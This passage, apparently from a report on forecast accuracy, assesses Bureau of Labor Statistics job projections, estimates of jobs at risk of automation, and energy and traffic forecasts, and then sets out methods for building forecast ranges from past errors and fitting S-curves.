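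In the 1990s the trend rule did worse. Stekler and Thomas measured the share of jobs that would have to change occupation for the projected mix to match the actual one in 2000. For major groups this was 2.1% for the BLS projection, 3.1% for a forecast of no change in shares and 4.5% for one that continued the 1976–88 trend. BLS was less successful at identifying the fastest-growing occupations, and only 6 of the 20 it projected were among the actual top 20. The correlation between its projected growth rankings and the actual ones was 0.43 for occupations and 0.64 for industries, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The trend rule also scored 0.64 for industries.

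The abstract of Fullerton (2003), *Evaluating the BLS labor force projections to 2000*, attributes the misses in the 1988–2000 projections mainly to the staffing patterns and the "conservative nature of the projections". According to Stekler and Thomas, however, BLS's own evaluators found occupations in which analysts had expected automation that never came. BLS's *Assessing the 1988-2000 employment growth projections* counts 12 occupations that BLS expected to grow much faster than average but that shrank, or the reverse.

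The longest comparison goes back 80 years, to when BLS described job prospects in words. Maxim Massenkoff used a language model to turn those descriptions into numbers. Marginal Revolution's *Predicting Job Loss?* (2025) reports that occupations with strong forecasts grew significantly more than those with weak ones, but that the forecasts were not much better than assuming the previous decade's growth would continue. Some of the reasoning about technology was odd. In 1963, for example, BLS expected supersonic airliners to slow the growth of airline employment because each plane could carry more traffic.

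BLS compares its labour force and industry projections with a ten-year trend, but its occupational projections with the no-change rule. Scoring the occupational projections against both rules would be a harder test, and the results from the 1980s and 1990s suggest that neither rule is always the stronger benchmark.

### Occupations that technology changed

Average accuracy hides errors for the individual occupations that people look up. In 2010 BLS projected that the number of telemarketers would grow by 7% over the decade, but it fell by almost half. This error hardly affects the summed score because telemarketers are such a small part of the workforce.

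The BLS projected too little growth for data scientists. Heppner puts their growth at 553%, against a BLS projection of 23%, so employment was more than five times the projected level. CRE Daily's *Data Scientists Lead US Office Job Growth In 2024* gives almost the same growth, 551%, for 2019 to 2024. If the two figures cover the same years, the occupation grew many times more in five years than the BLS projected for ten. Some of the increase may come from reclassification, because data scientists first got their own occupational code in the 2018 revision, and employers may since have moved existing analysts into it. Reclassification would explain only part of the error. Heppner argues that early signs of demand were visible.

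BLS projected that employment of retail sales staff would stay stable, but it began to fall after 2014. The agency may have started from misleading data. Heppner notes that Census data showed an earlier downturn and suggests that the BLS survey had trouble with small businesses and people with several jobs. Later projections showed only a slow decline. Route Fifty's *Why Nerds and Nurses Are Taking Over the U.S. Economy* (2017) reports that BLS expected clothing and department stores to lose about 150,000 jobs in ten years, although they had already lost 120,000 in two. BLS also expected warehouse employment to grow only slightly faster than the rest of the economy, because machines already did much of the sorting.

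Secretaries are the clearest case of excessive caution, because BLS could have made a more accurate projection without any new information, just by extending the existing trend. Their number had been falling for a long time, but BLS projected that it would level off. Extending the trend would not have helped for data scientists, because there was hardly any trend to extend.

BLS also can't easily count the drivers ride-hailing brought into the taxi trade. Its staffing survey covers employers, but most Uber and Lyft drivers work for themselves. For self-employed people, BLS relies on a household survey and assumes one job per person. It has not estimated second jobs since 2008, so a teacher who drives for Uber in the evenings counts only as a teacher. The household sample is also small, so analysts project self-employment in each occupation for the whole economy rather than by industry.

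The number of for-hire vehicles in New York roughly tripled between 2010 and 2019 while taxis lost passengers. How much of such growth appears in the BLS figures depends on how many drivers treat the apps as their main job. An accuracy score for this occupation would therefore reflect the survey as much as the model. Even a perfect count of drivers would have given cab drivers little warning, because they lost passengers to another kind of driver.

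Telemarketers, retail staff and drivers are often described as threatened by automation. In 2022, BLS compared lists of such occupations with its own data and found little sign of a general acceleration in job losses.

### The business-cycle defence

BLS attributes much of its error in projecting total job growth to the business cycle. It says that growth in 2014–24 exceeded the projection because of the recovery from the 2007–09 recession and the expansion after the pandemic. According to BLS, growth in 2008–18 fell short because the recovery took unusually long. BLS (2014) says that its projections "represent long-term structural changes in the economy".

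It is fair to blame a recession for errors when the target year falls in one, since nobody can date a recession ten years ahead. The projections for 1975 assumed 3% unemployment, but that year brought a deep recession, so Bishop and Carter compared them with 1974. Rosenthal makes a similar point about the projections for 1968–80 and 1984–95. Total employment ended 4–6% above them but had been within 1% of them two years earlier, so the error was unlikely to have misled anyone choosing a career. BLS decided not to evaluate its 2010–20 projections because of the pandemic. It could have compared them with 2019 to show whether it had foreseen the changes in the mix of jobs.

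For 2014–24 the defence is much weaker, because BLS assumes full employment in the target year, so a projection that starts in a weak year already includes the recovery. In 2014 the agency explained that its previous edition projected fast growth in construction and some other occupations because they were starting from unusually low levels. Recovery alone can't explain why growth was twice the projection. If unemployment in 2024 had been two percentage points lower than BLS assumed, employment would have been only about 2% higher than projected, which is a third of the gap between projected and actual employment.

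The rest of the error probably comes from a structural factor, the size of the workforce. According to Baker's *Fewer Immigrants Means Fewer Workers, Less Growth*, the economy added 19.2 million jobs between 2014 and 2024, and immigrants accounted for 6.6 million of them. The Census Bureau's projections would have included some of that immigration, so 6.6 million is an upper limit on this part of the error. A low population projection also explained why the 1995 labour force projection was too low.

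The business cycle also does not explain most errors in the projected mix of jobs, although it does affect the mix because recessions hit construction and factory work hardest. Construction provides the strongest evidence for a business-cycle effect. BLS did slightly worse than the no-change rule for construction jobs between 2008 and 2018, a period that began in recession, and much better than the rule for 2014–24. But construction accounted for only about 6% of the summed error across detailed occupations in 2008–18, compared with about 19% for office and administrative work. Heppner describes the decline in secretarial and administrative jobs as long-standing, so the business cycle is unlikely to explain it.

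Whether an error matters also depends on who uses the projection. For people choosing what to train for, a moderate error in projected growth often matters little, because in most occupations far more openings come from people leaving than from growth. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers and 10% leave each year. Growth of 6.5% over a decade adds about 650 openings a year to the 10,000 vacated, and growth of 12.9% adds about 1,290. Total openings differ by only 6%, too little to change most people's choice. But if half the jobs disappear over the decade, as they did in telemarketing, employers leave about 5,000 of the vacated posts unfilled each year, and a newcomer has roughly half the openings the projection implied.

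## Estimates of jobs lost to automation

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics builds its job projections from population, spending and staffing patterns. Since 2013 governments have also published a simpler figure, the share of jobs "at risk" of automation. Researchers rate how much of each occupation's work machines could do, then add up the workers in occupations that score above a threshold. The calculation is not a simulation, because it leaves out employers, wages, prices and dates.

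These scores are included with the simulations because officials used them to tell the public what to expect. The best-known American example is the White House report *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), which says that "some specific predictions are possible". Even a 2022 article from the Bureau of Labor Statistics describes the most famous score as a forecast that the number of jobs would fall by 47% in 20 years, but the researchers who produced the score never claimed this.

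### Seventy hand-labelled occupations

Nearly every official figure goes back to *The Future of Employment* (2013), by the Oxford University researchers Frey and Osborne. They started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of the tasks and skills in each occupation, which gave them usable data on 702 occupations. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they read the descriptions of 70 occupations and labelled each one 1 if they judged that computer-controlled equipment could do all its tasks and 0 if not. They chose only occupations they felt sure about.

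To score the other 632, they picked nine O\*NET ratings of things that machines did badly. Three concern physical work (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and cramped working spaces), two concern creativity (originality and fine arts), and four concern dealing with people (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion and caring for others). They fitted a classifier, a statistical program that sorts cases into categories, to the 70 labelled occupations. It gave every occupation a value f, which is higher the more its ratings resemble those of the occupations labelled 1, and converted that value into a probability:

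probability of computerisation = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−f))

An f of 0 gives a 50% probability of automation, and an f of 2 gives 88%. Frey and Osborne called an occupation high-risk if its probability exceeded 70%. These occupations employed 47% of American workers in 2010, or about 65 million people. Another 19% of workers were in medium-risk occupations and 33% in low-risk ones.

The researchers tested the classifier by fitting it to half of the 70 labels and using it to predict the other half, and repeated this 100 times. It ranked a randomly chosen occupation labelled 1 above a randomly chosen one labelled 0 in 89% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the labels were consistent with the nine ratings, but a consistent set of wrong labels would also have passed the test. Nobody could compare the labels with actual job losses, because employers had barely begun to use the technology.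 In *Behind the headline number*, Coelli and Borland identify the subjective labelling as an especially serious problem with the study.

Frey and Osborne wrote that they made "no attempt to forecast future changes in the occupational composition" of the labour market and considered only the replacement of workers, not the jobs that technology might create. Their time frame was an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". But readers had some reason to take the 47% as a forecast, because Frey and Osborne also wrote that high-scoring occupations were likely to give way to computers "relatively soon" and described a first wave that would replace most transport workers and office staff.

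### The White House and the drivers

The White House report of December 2016 cited both the 47% estimate and a 9% estimate from researchers at the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. It also said that automation would put pressure on 83% of jobs paying less than $20 an hour, 31% of those paying $20–40 and 4% of those paying more. But the axis of the accompanying chart is labelled "Median Probability of Automation", so the 83% may be the median probability of automation for low-paid jobs, not the share of those jobs under pressure.

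White House economists made the report's estimate for drivers themselves. They listed the occupations that consist mainly of driving and weighted each by the share of its jobs that automated vehicles threatened. They set the weights by judgement, using job descriptions, case studies and surveys of existing and planned technology. School-bus drivers got a low weight because they also look after children.

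| Occupation | Jobs in May 2015 | Weight | Jobs threatened or substantially altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy truck drivers | 1,678,000 | 80–100% | 1,343,000–1,678,000 |
| Light truck and delivery drivers | 827,000 | 20–60% | 165,000–496,000 |
| School and special-client bus drivers | 506,000 | 30–40% | 152,000–202,000 |
| Self-employed ride-hailing drivers | 364,000 | 90–100% | 328,000–364,000 |
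| Taxi drivers and chauffeurs | 181,000 | 60–100% | 109,000–181,000 |
| Transit and intercity bus drivers | 169,000 | 60–100% | 101,000–169,000 |
| Total | 3,724,000 | 59–83% | 2.2–3.1 million |

The economists warned that the total left out any new jobs and that the changes might take "years or decades". Because the estimate has no target year, nobody can show it to be wrong or score it as a forecast. The range also understates the uncertainty because it varies only the weights. Heavy-truck driving accounts for more than half of the total, with a weight of at least 80%, but the occupation includes people such as cement-truck drivers, who do not drive the long highway routes that suit automation best.

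### Lower figures from the same labels

The 9% estimate came from Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*. They argued that machines take over tasks rather than whole occupations, and that people with the same job title do different tasks. Frey and Osborne gave bookkeeping and accounting clerks a 98% probability of automation, but only 24% of those clerks did their jobs without group work or face-to-face contact. Retail salespeople were given a 92% probability, but only 4% worked without either.

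Arntz and colleagues therefore used an OECD survey in which individual workers reported their tasks. They matched Frey and Osborne's scores to the Americans in the survey, then estimated how the score varied with each person's tasks, education and other characteristics:

predicted score = sum of (weight × characteristic)

The survey recorded occupations only in broad groups, so each person matched several scores. The researchers ran the estimate repeatedly, each time giving more weight to the scores that best fitted the person's characteristics, until the weights settled. They then applied the result to 21 countries. In the United States, 9% of workers had a predicted score of 70% or more. The average across countries was also 9%, ranging from 6% in South Korea to 12% in Austria.

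The fall from 47% to 9% is partly a correction based on better evidence, but some of it is probably a product of the method. Predictions from an equation that explains only part of the variation in a score are less spread out than the score itself, so fewer of them pass 70%. The consultancy PwC made this kind of criticism. According to ONS, PwC chose different characteristics, got a better fit and put the American share at 38%.

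The OECD revised its figure two years later. *Automation, skills use and training*, by Nedelkoska and Quintini, used finer occupational groups and measures closer to Frey and Osborne's original list of things machines did badly. It estimated that 14% of jobs in OECD countries were at high risk of automation. According to Broecke, the OECD now adds that another third could change significantly.

Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) adapted the 2016 method for England. ONS (2019) reported that about 1.5 million jobs, or 7.4% of those it analysed, were at high risk of having "some of their duties and tasks" automated. That wording describes a much milder outcome than the one Frey and Osborne had labelled, in which a machine does every task in the job.

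The ONS figure is several steps away from any observation of automation. The agency converted the American scores to British occupation codes and estimated how they varied among 8,892 people in the OECD survey. Its larger labour survey had no questions about tasks, so the agency predicted each respondent's score from broad occupation, education, age, sex, region and similar characteristics. Two people doing identical work could get different scores because one was older. ONS reported that 15.7% of workers aged 20–24 had high-risk jobs but only 1.3% of those aged 35–39, and the prediction method may account for some of that gap.

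| Estimate | Area | Share of jobs at high risk |
|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | United States | 47% |
| PwC | United States | 38% |
| Arntz and colleagues | United States | 9% |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini | OECD countries | 14% |
| Frey and Osborne's method, applied by ONS | United Kingdom | 35% |
| PwC | United Kingdom | 30% |
| ONS | England | 7.4% |

The American estimates differ by a factor of five. The choice of threshold matters as much as the choice of model. ONS notes that the consultancy McKinsey found fewer than 5% of occupations fully automatable, but that counting occupations in which at least 70% of tasks could be automated would raise the share to around 30%. The OECD and ONS figures are all based on Frey and Osborne's assessment, so their agreement on a low number is not independent confirmation.

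### What happened to the high-risk occupations

Frey and Osborne's scores did help predict which occupations would do badly. *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay, 2020) compared them with the change in each occupation's share of the American workforce from 2010 to 2019. The scores explained 18.5% of the variation in these changes, and the BLS projections explained 25.6%. Together they explained about 34%, so the scores contained information that the BLS projections lacked. An index of how easily firms could move each occupation's work abroad explained only 6.5%.

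This test is less strict than the BLS evaluations in the previous section. Atalay fitted a line through the results after the fact, and the percentage shows how closely occupations follow that line, whatever its slope. A set of scores could therefore do equally well whether the riskiest occupations shrank by 5% or by 50%. The test also uses shares of the workforce, so it leaves out the total number of jobs. The scores had a correlation of 0.79 with a standard measure of how routine an occupation's tasks are, so much of their success may have come from the long decline of routine work, which was well under way before 2013.

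Other countries show the same pattern. The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021) uses the risk estimates behind the 14% figure and tracks employment in 38 occupational groups in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by an average of 6% in the riskier half of the groups and 18% in the safer half. Countries with more high-risk jobs did not have slower employment growth. The recovery from the financial crisis raised employment, but the OECD found that it did not explain why risk and growth were unrelated across countries.

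The ranking was badly wrong for some occupations. Food preparation assistants had the highest risk, 50%, but the second-fastest job growth, behind computing professionals. Sales workers were one of the six groups that shrank, and their risk score in the OECD's chart is slightly below average, although the OECD writes that all six had been at high risk.

For the United States, Handel examined 27 occupations that well-known books and papers had cited as vulnerable to robots and AI, in the 2022 BLS article. Together they grew by 7.5% from 2008 to 2018, faster than total employment, which grew by 6.6%. BLS had projected 7.8%. That near-perfect result came from two errors that offset each other:

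| Group | Projected growth, 2008–18 | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 occupations that earlier computing had hardly affected | 8.7% | 13.9% |
| 17 occupations that earlier computing had already affected | 7.1% | 2.7% |
| All 27 | 7.8% | 7.5% |

The occupations that grew include truck drivers (up 8.9%), fast-food workers (up 30%) and translators (up 49%). Those that shrank include telemarketers, whose numbers halved, and computer programmers, whose numbers fell by 41%. BLS attributes most of the decline in telemarketers to "do not call" registries and caller ID, and expects offshoring to cause most of any further fall in programmers. A test based on employment growth therefore counts a high automation-risk score for telemarketers as correct, even though the score was probably wrong about the cause.

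Handel also calculated how unusual a 47% fall would be. An occupation that shrinks by 25% in each of two decades loses 44% of its jobs. Only 15% of occupations, with 9% of the jobs, shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018. The article's evidence is narrow because it covers occupations that writers happened to mention, and its employment data predate recent AI systems.

A Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026) tests Frey and Osborne's risk categories against employment and pay from 2019 to 2024. The comparison covers 73 occupations, about a tenth of the original 702, according to Broady's slides. The pandemic hit restaurants, shops and travel hardest during this period, for reasons unrelated to automation, so even a clear pattern would be hard to attribute to technology.

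Frey and Osborne's ranking may now be out of date. They expected originality, persuasion and social skill to protect jobs for "the next decades", but programs that write, draw and converse have since weakened that protection. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) compares five measures of how exposed occupations are to automation or AI. Frey and Osborne's score tends to be higher for low-paid occupations (a correlation with wages of −0.56), whereas the average of the five tends to be higher for well-paid ones (0.30). The score's success up to 2019 is therefore weak evidence about who will lose work to current AI.

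### Why a fair ranking can give a bad total

Arntz and colleagues warned against equating jobs at risk with expected job losses, partly because workers can switch tasks. For example, Handel cites research showing that document review made up only about 4% of lawyers' billed hours, so lawyers would keep most of their work even if software did all the review. Commentators had taken software that can read through the documents in a lawsuit as a threat to lawyers.

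Estimates of job losses can also be too high because employers may not buy a machine that works. Frey and Osborne considered only whether equipment could do a job, not whether it would be cheaper than a person. In 2012 a San Francisco start-up demonstrated a machine that reportedly made 350 hamburgers an hour and would pay for itself within a year, but American fast-food employment kept growing.

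Lower prices are the hardest effect to see in a score. Automation makes a product cheaper, customers buy more of it, and the extra sales create work for the people who still do part of the job. Take an invented trade in which 10,000 translators produce 1 million documents a year at $100 each, of which $80 pays for labour. Software that costs almost nothing halves the labour per document, and competition cuts the price to $60. The number of jobs then depends on the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise for each 1% fall in price:

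jobs afterwards = 10,000 × 0.5 × (60 ÷ 100)^(−elasticity)

| Elasticity | Documents sold | Translators employed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| 0.5 | 1,290,000 | 6,500 |
| 1 | 1,670,000 | 8,300 |
| 1.5 | 2,150,000 | 10,800 |
| 2 | 2,780,000 | 13,900 |

The same software halves the workforce in the first row and enlarges it by 39% in the last. Employment stays level at an elasticity of about 1.36. The automation score is identical in every row because the tasks and the technology are the same. A forecaster would need an estimate of demand for each occupation's product to turn the score into a number of jobs, and none of the published shares includes one.

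Cash machines are the usual real example of employment growing despite automation. The American Action Forum's *Understanding job loss predictions from artificial intelligence* quotes the economist James Bessen, who found that they cut the number of tellers in an average urban bank branch from about 21 to 13. Branches became cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and the number of tellers rose. On those figures, cheaper branches alone would explain the rise only if the number of branches grew by more than 62%, so other causes probably helped. This kind of job growth can also end. Handel points out that warehouse jobs will stop growing if online shopping levels off while automation continues.

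The OECD found that countries with a higher average risk of automation in 2012 had faster productivity growth afterwards, which could have lowered prices and supported employment. It calls this evidence suggestive, and countries such as Norway and Slovakia also differ in many other ways.

### Driving jobs since the 2016 estimate

Heavy truck driving is the most important occupation in the White House estimate, and it had not shrunk by the end of the decade. BLS counted 2.03 million heavy truck drivers in 2019, up from 1.96 million a year earlier, and projected 2.06 million for 2029. BLS assumed almost no loss to automation in an occupation where the White House thought at least 80% of jobs were under threat.

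Robotaxis have advanced further, and companies such as Waymo now sell driverless rides in several American cities. But taxi and ride-hailing drivers held only about 440,000 to 545,000 of the 2.2–3.1 million jobs in the estimate, so replacing all of them would account for about a fifth of the predicted disruption.

Official statistics are a poor measure of how many drivers robotaxis have displaced so far, because Bureau of Labor Statistics data leave out many ride-hailing drivers. The White House had to extrapolate its own figure of 364,000 from Uber's earlier growth. A driver who loses a third of the week's trips to robotaxis still counts as a driver, so the losses would appear first in earnings and hours.

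Cheaper rides will probably not save these jobs the way cheaper branches helped bank tellers. Each new branch still needed tellers for part of its work, but extra robotaxi trips need no drivers. The extra trips would create some repair and maintenance jobs, as the White House expected, mostly for people with other skills. The best evidence on drivers would come from comparing ride-hailing companies' records of trips and pay in cities with and without robotaxis.

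## Errors the cases share and methods that reduce them

The forecasts for traffic, energy and jobs came from very different models, but many of them went wrong in similar ways. Where an error had several causes, the last column gives the one that seems to account for most of it.

| Case | Forecast | Outcome | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York ride-hailing, 2016 study | App trips replace taxi trips, "modest" slowing | Ridership tripled; half of users had switched from transit | Behaviour |
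| San Francisco traffic, model rerun for 2016 | Delay up 22% since 2010 | Up 62% | Ride-hailing missing from model |
| Electric cars, world, 2021 outlook | 10% of sales in 2025 | 25% | Uptake |
| Electric cars, US, 2014 outlook | 2% of sales in 2040 | 9.1% in 2025 | Cost |
| Solar power, US, 2010 outlook | 19 TWh in 2021 | 164 TWh | Cost |
| Wind power, US, 2010 outlook | 199 TWh in 2021 | 380 TWh | Policy |
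| Natural gas, US, 2009 outlook | 19.6 trillion cubic feet in 2020 | 33.5 trillion | Cost |
| Solar power, world, 2018 outlook | About 100 GW added a year | Over 600 GW in 2025 | Cost |
| Data centres, US, 2007 report | 107 TWh in 2011 | About 68 TWh | Uptake (fewer servers) |
| Data centres, US, 2016 report | 73 TWh in 2020 | Roughly 80–100 TWh | Uptake (more servers) |
| All jobs, US, 2014 projections | Up 6.5% by 2024 | Up 12.9% | Size of the workforce |
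| Office jobs, US, 2014 projections | Share of jobs down about 0.6 points | Down 2.1 points | Uptake |
| Driving jobs, US, 2016 estimate | 2.2–3.1 million threatened, no date | Truck-driving jobs still growing in 2019 | Employers' decisions missing from estimate |

Most of the forecasts were too low for the growing technology. Forecasts for what it replaced, such as coal power or office work, tended to be too high.

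### Recurring errors

A travel or car-sales model can assign people only to the options it includes. San Francisco's model assigned no trips to ride-hailing, however cheap it became. EIA's model had no electric car with a 300-mile range until the 2018 outlook, and BLS had no separate code for data scientists until 2018. Analysts usually add a category once the technology is common enough to notice, so early forecasts, which planners need most, are the most likely to lack it.

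Even when a technology is on the list, analysts may have estimated the equations for it from behaviour that predates it. New York surveyed riders in September 2015, before the price of shared rides fell. The 2016 data-centre forecast relied on data from a decade in which power per server hardly changed. Around 1980, just before microcomputers spread through offices, BLS analysts held most staffing shares constant. Models of car buyers' choices magnify such errors when a new type of car has a small share of sales.

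Several forecasts treated total use as fixed, so every new use had to replace an old one. New York's analysts assumed that app trips replaced taxi trips, and the simulation of shared taxis in Manhattan assumed that cheap rides would attract nobody from the subway. This made the forecasts of extra traffic too low. The same assumption makes estimates of job losses too high when automation lowers prices and increases sales. It also overstates the oil saved by electric cars whose buyers would otherwise have chosen a hybrid.

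Assuming that costs and growth would stay near their recent values caused errors in both directions. The IEA kept solar installations flat and EIA expected slow progress in shale drilling, so their forecasts were too low. Koomey's *Surprise!: US data center electricity use has been growing slowly for years* quotes the government laboratory's estimates that data centres' electricity use grew by nearly 90% from 2000 to 2005, 24% from 2005 to 2010 and 4% from 2010 to 2014. The 2007 forecast was too high because it extended the fast growth, and the 2016 forecast was too low because it assumed that use would grow only another 4% by 2020.

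Most official baselines also assume that current law won't change. EIA's *Summary of Legislation and Regulations in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026) sets the cut-off at December 2025 and excludes proposed rules and later laws and court rulings. Assuming unchanged law made EIA's wind projections too low and will probably make its latest electric-car projection far too high. New York's 2019 model assumed that the pause on new licences would end, as the law then provided, but the city kept the restriction.

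The published ranges were usually too narrow. Analysts tend to change one input at a time, but in practice several are wrong at once. Two inputs that each raise a result by 30% raise it by 69% together, well outside the range found by testing them separately. Kaack, Apt and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical prediction intervals improve energy forecasting*, checked the side cases in EIA's outlooks from 2003 to 2014. On average, the range from the lowest case to the highest contained only 14% of the actual values. The White House range for driving jobs varied only the weights, and New York's 2016 study gave no range.

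Many of these forecasts were never checked against outcomes, and some could not be. New York's study gave no figure for speed or mileage in 2020, and the White House gave no date for the driving jobs it forecast would be lost. BLS did not evaluate its 2010–20 projections because of the pandemic. The energy-modelling paper *Detail or uncertainty?* (2022) used the British government's past projections to estimate how wrong new ones might be, but could not do the same with National Grid's scenarios from 2011 to 2019 because the company had reported them inconsistently.

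Later writers can also misreport a forecast. An article in the trade magazine Mission Critical, *Integrating Existing and Innovative Strategies in Data Centers*, says the 2007 report predicted that global use would double between 2005 and 2010. The report covered only American data centres, and its forecast ran from 2006 to 2011.

### Why official forecasts can't simply be raised

Many of these forecasts were too low, but raising all official forecasts of new technologies to compensate would have made the 2007 data-centre forecast worse and would push EIA's latest electric-car projection even further above current sales. Some electric-car forecasts from investors and enthusiasts were far too high.

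Kaack and colleagues tested this kind of correction on 18 quantities in EIA's outlooks, including oil production, electricity sales and coal prices. They shifted each new projection by the typical error of earlier ones. This improved the projections for coal production and home energy use but made most of the others less accurate. A model's bias can change when analysts revise the model or when the trend it missed ends.

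### Forecasts that change their own outcome

A forecast can alter what it describes if people act on it. In New York, a forecast that ride-hailing apps would have modest effects on traffic helped defeat a proposed 1% cap on growth in hired cars. Mays (2016), in *City Study Thwarts Pols' Accusation That Uber Causes Traffic Congestion*, reported the 2016 study as proof that the apps did not contribute to congestion. The City of New York had described them as contributing to congestion but not causing its recent increase. No cap followed, and ridership tripled. Under the cap, the apps could have added little traffic, and the forecast would have looked much better.

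The city's August 2018 pause on new for-hire vehicle licenses was slow to take effect. According to the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission and Department of Transportation, the number of for-hire vehicles grew by 5,000 more by June 2019, mostly because the city was still processing applications it had received before the pause. Anyone scoring a forecast for 2020 would need to allow for both the policy and this delay.

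A forecast can prompt action to prevent the outcome it warns of. Alongside their 2007 data-centre forecast, Brown and colleagues recommended standard measures of efficiency, savings in federal data centres and a challenge to private companies. The Department of Energy then set a goal, in a fact sheet, of cutting the projected use by 10%, or 10.7 TWh a year, by 2011.

Actual use was about 39 TWh below the projection. Even if data centres fully met the goal, and did so only because of the forecast, that would explain just over a quarter of the gap. Mission Critical reports that worldwide use grew by 56% from 2005 to 2010, although analysts had expected it to about double. American policy can hardly explain that shortfall, so most of the American gap was probably a genuine forecasting error.

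Wagenvoort (2026) argues in the Oxford doctoral thesis *A brief exploration of S-curves* that low forecasts can also be self-fulfilling. If governments and companies expect little solar power, they build power plants and power lines suited to other fuels, which slows solar's growth. The thesis does not measure this effect. If it is large, the low solar forecasts were even worse than they look, because they held back the growth that evaluators compare them with.

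These effects make scoring harder because nobody can observe what would have happened without the forecast. A forecaster whose warning doesn't come true can always say that the warning worked. Agencies can limit this excuse by publishing two figures in advance, one with the policy and one without. Brown and colleagues partly did so, estimating that the best available practices could cut use by up to 55%, to about 48 TWh. The outcome of 68 TWh was between that figure and the 107 TWh projection, but it doesn't show how much the policies achieved because other causes also reduced the number of servers in those years.

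### Ranges built from past errors

Weather forecasters draw the cone around a hurricane's expected track from the errors in their earlier forecasts. Kaack and colleagues applied this idea to EIA's reference cases. For each of the 18 quantities, they calculated the errors in past projections by number of years ahead. The spread of past five-year errors gives the range for a new five-year projection, and the spread of ten-year errors, which is usually larger, gives the range for a ten-year one.

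If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, a range that should contain the outcome eight times out of ten is:

range = forecast ÷ (1 ± 1.28 × standard deviation of past errors)

The standard deviation measures how spread out the errors were, with each error expressed as a share of the actual value. If an agency projects electricity sales of 4,000 TWh, and the errors in its past projections that far ahead had a standard deviation of 10%, the range is about 3,550 to 4,590 TWh.

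Kaack and colleagues compared four versions of the method. One used the past errors as they were, and another shifted them so that the middle error was zero. The other two used bell curves, one fitted to the past errors and one to past changes in the quantity itself. They built the ranges from data for 1985–2002 and tested them on the outlooks from 2003 to 2014, leaving out 2009. Their score punishes a range for being far from the outcome and also for being wide:

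score = average distance from the range's values to the outcome − ½ × average distance between two values in the range

Lower scores are better. If a forecast gives a single value, the second term is zero and the score is the size of the error. Without a penalty for width, an agency could get a perfect record by publishing ranges too wide to be useful.

The bell curve fitted to past errors ranked first for 9 of the 18 quantities and second for 5 more. It did significantly better than EIA's side cases for almost all the quantities. But the reference case at the centre of the range was often inaccurate. A forecast of no change was more accurate than EIA's for 10 of the 18 quantities, although it had an advantage in this period because several long trends had just ended.

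The method assumes that future errors will resemble past ones, which is least likely when a new technology arrives. None of the 18 quantities was solar or wind power, so the test provides little evidence about the technologies that EIA got most wrong. The record is also short, at about 30 outlooks, and successive outlooks often share mistakes. Kaack and colleagues add that a bell curve may understate the chance of extreme errors.

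Ranges built from past forecast errors can fail in an extreme year. *Prediction intervals for economic fixed-event forecasts* (2022) used past errors in economic forecasts to build ranges meant to contain the outcome 80% of the time. In one example for economic growth, the range was 0.34 percentage points either side of the forecast for the current year and 2.01 points for the next. The ranges failed to cover the errors for Germany and the United States in 2020, when the pandemic struck. Forecasts made before the pandemic were far too high, and some made around the middle of the year were too low.

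### Growth curves

Many technologies spread along an S-curve, with slow growth at first, then fast growth, then a levelling off. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

level = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−growth rate × (year − midpoint)))

The midpoint is the year in which the technology reaches half its ceiling. A forecaster fits the curve to the data so far and uses it to project later growth. But early data look almost the same whether the ceiling is low or high, because early growth is close to exponential in both cases.

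Wagenvoort measured the resulting error by generating 10,000 artificial technologies with known ceilings and fitting curves to their early years. When a technology had reached 5% of its ceiling, the typical estimate of the ceiling was only 40% of its true value. The bias lasted until the technology had reached 30–40% of the ceiling. A more common fitting method, which makes the wrong assumption about the noise in these data, was less biased, but its estimates varied much more.

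The growth rate and the noise, meaning the random variation around the curve, came out about right even from early data. Wagenvoort therefore used them to generate new artificial curves with known ceilings, measured how far the fits fell short at the same stage, and scaled up the original estimate to match. These are the results at 5% of the ceiling:

| Fitting method | Typical estimate ÷ true ceiling | Middle half of estimates |
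|---|---|---|
| Matched to the noise | 0.4 | 0.20–0.55 |
| Common method | 0.7 | 0.2–20 |
| Matched to the noise, then corrected | About 1 | 0.6–1.25 |

The correction worked well on artificial data but probably overshoots on real data. The corrected forecast for solar capacity is 9,035 GW in 2030, up from 1,852 GW in 2024. The world added 634 GW in 2025 and should add about 550 GW in 2026, so reaching 9,035 GW would take about 1,500 GW a year from 2027 to 2030. The corrected forecast for electric cars is about 70% of sales in 2030, up from 25% in 2025. That would take a gain of 9 percentage points a year, about twice the average since 2020.

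Wagenvoort presents these figures as demonstrations and acknowledges that the real data were far noisier than the artificial data. The electric-car series also had only 15 yearly observations. Although Wagenvoort suggests it might, the bias does not fully explain the official errors, because EIA and the IEA did not fit S-curves to make their projections.

Another part of the thesis, written with co-authors, uses the history of other technologies to make up for the lack of early data. The researchers collected 1,362 data series and kept 120 technologies that had nearly finished growing, from medieval monasteries to mobile phones. An S-curve whose growth peaks slightly before the halfway point fitted them best. They then forecast each technology's later growth using only its early data. When a technology had reached 5% of its final level, the typical forecast was within a factor of two of the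 outcome, even decades ahead. The forecast ranges were slightly too narrow, so the researchers widened them.

For solar power in 2050, the method gives 80,000 TWh a year, with a 90% range of 13,000 to 470,000 TWh. All the world's power plants generated 31,000 TWh in 2024. The wide range fairly reflects how little can be learned from the early data, but it is of little use to a grid planner. For wind, which seems to be further along its curve, the range is much narrower, at 4,000 to 17,000 TWh.

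The curves use only past growth, so they can't show what a subsidy, a tax or a change in market rules would do. The 120 technologies also all succeeded, so a forecaster who applies their pattern to a young technology assumes that it will succeed too.

### Combining methods

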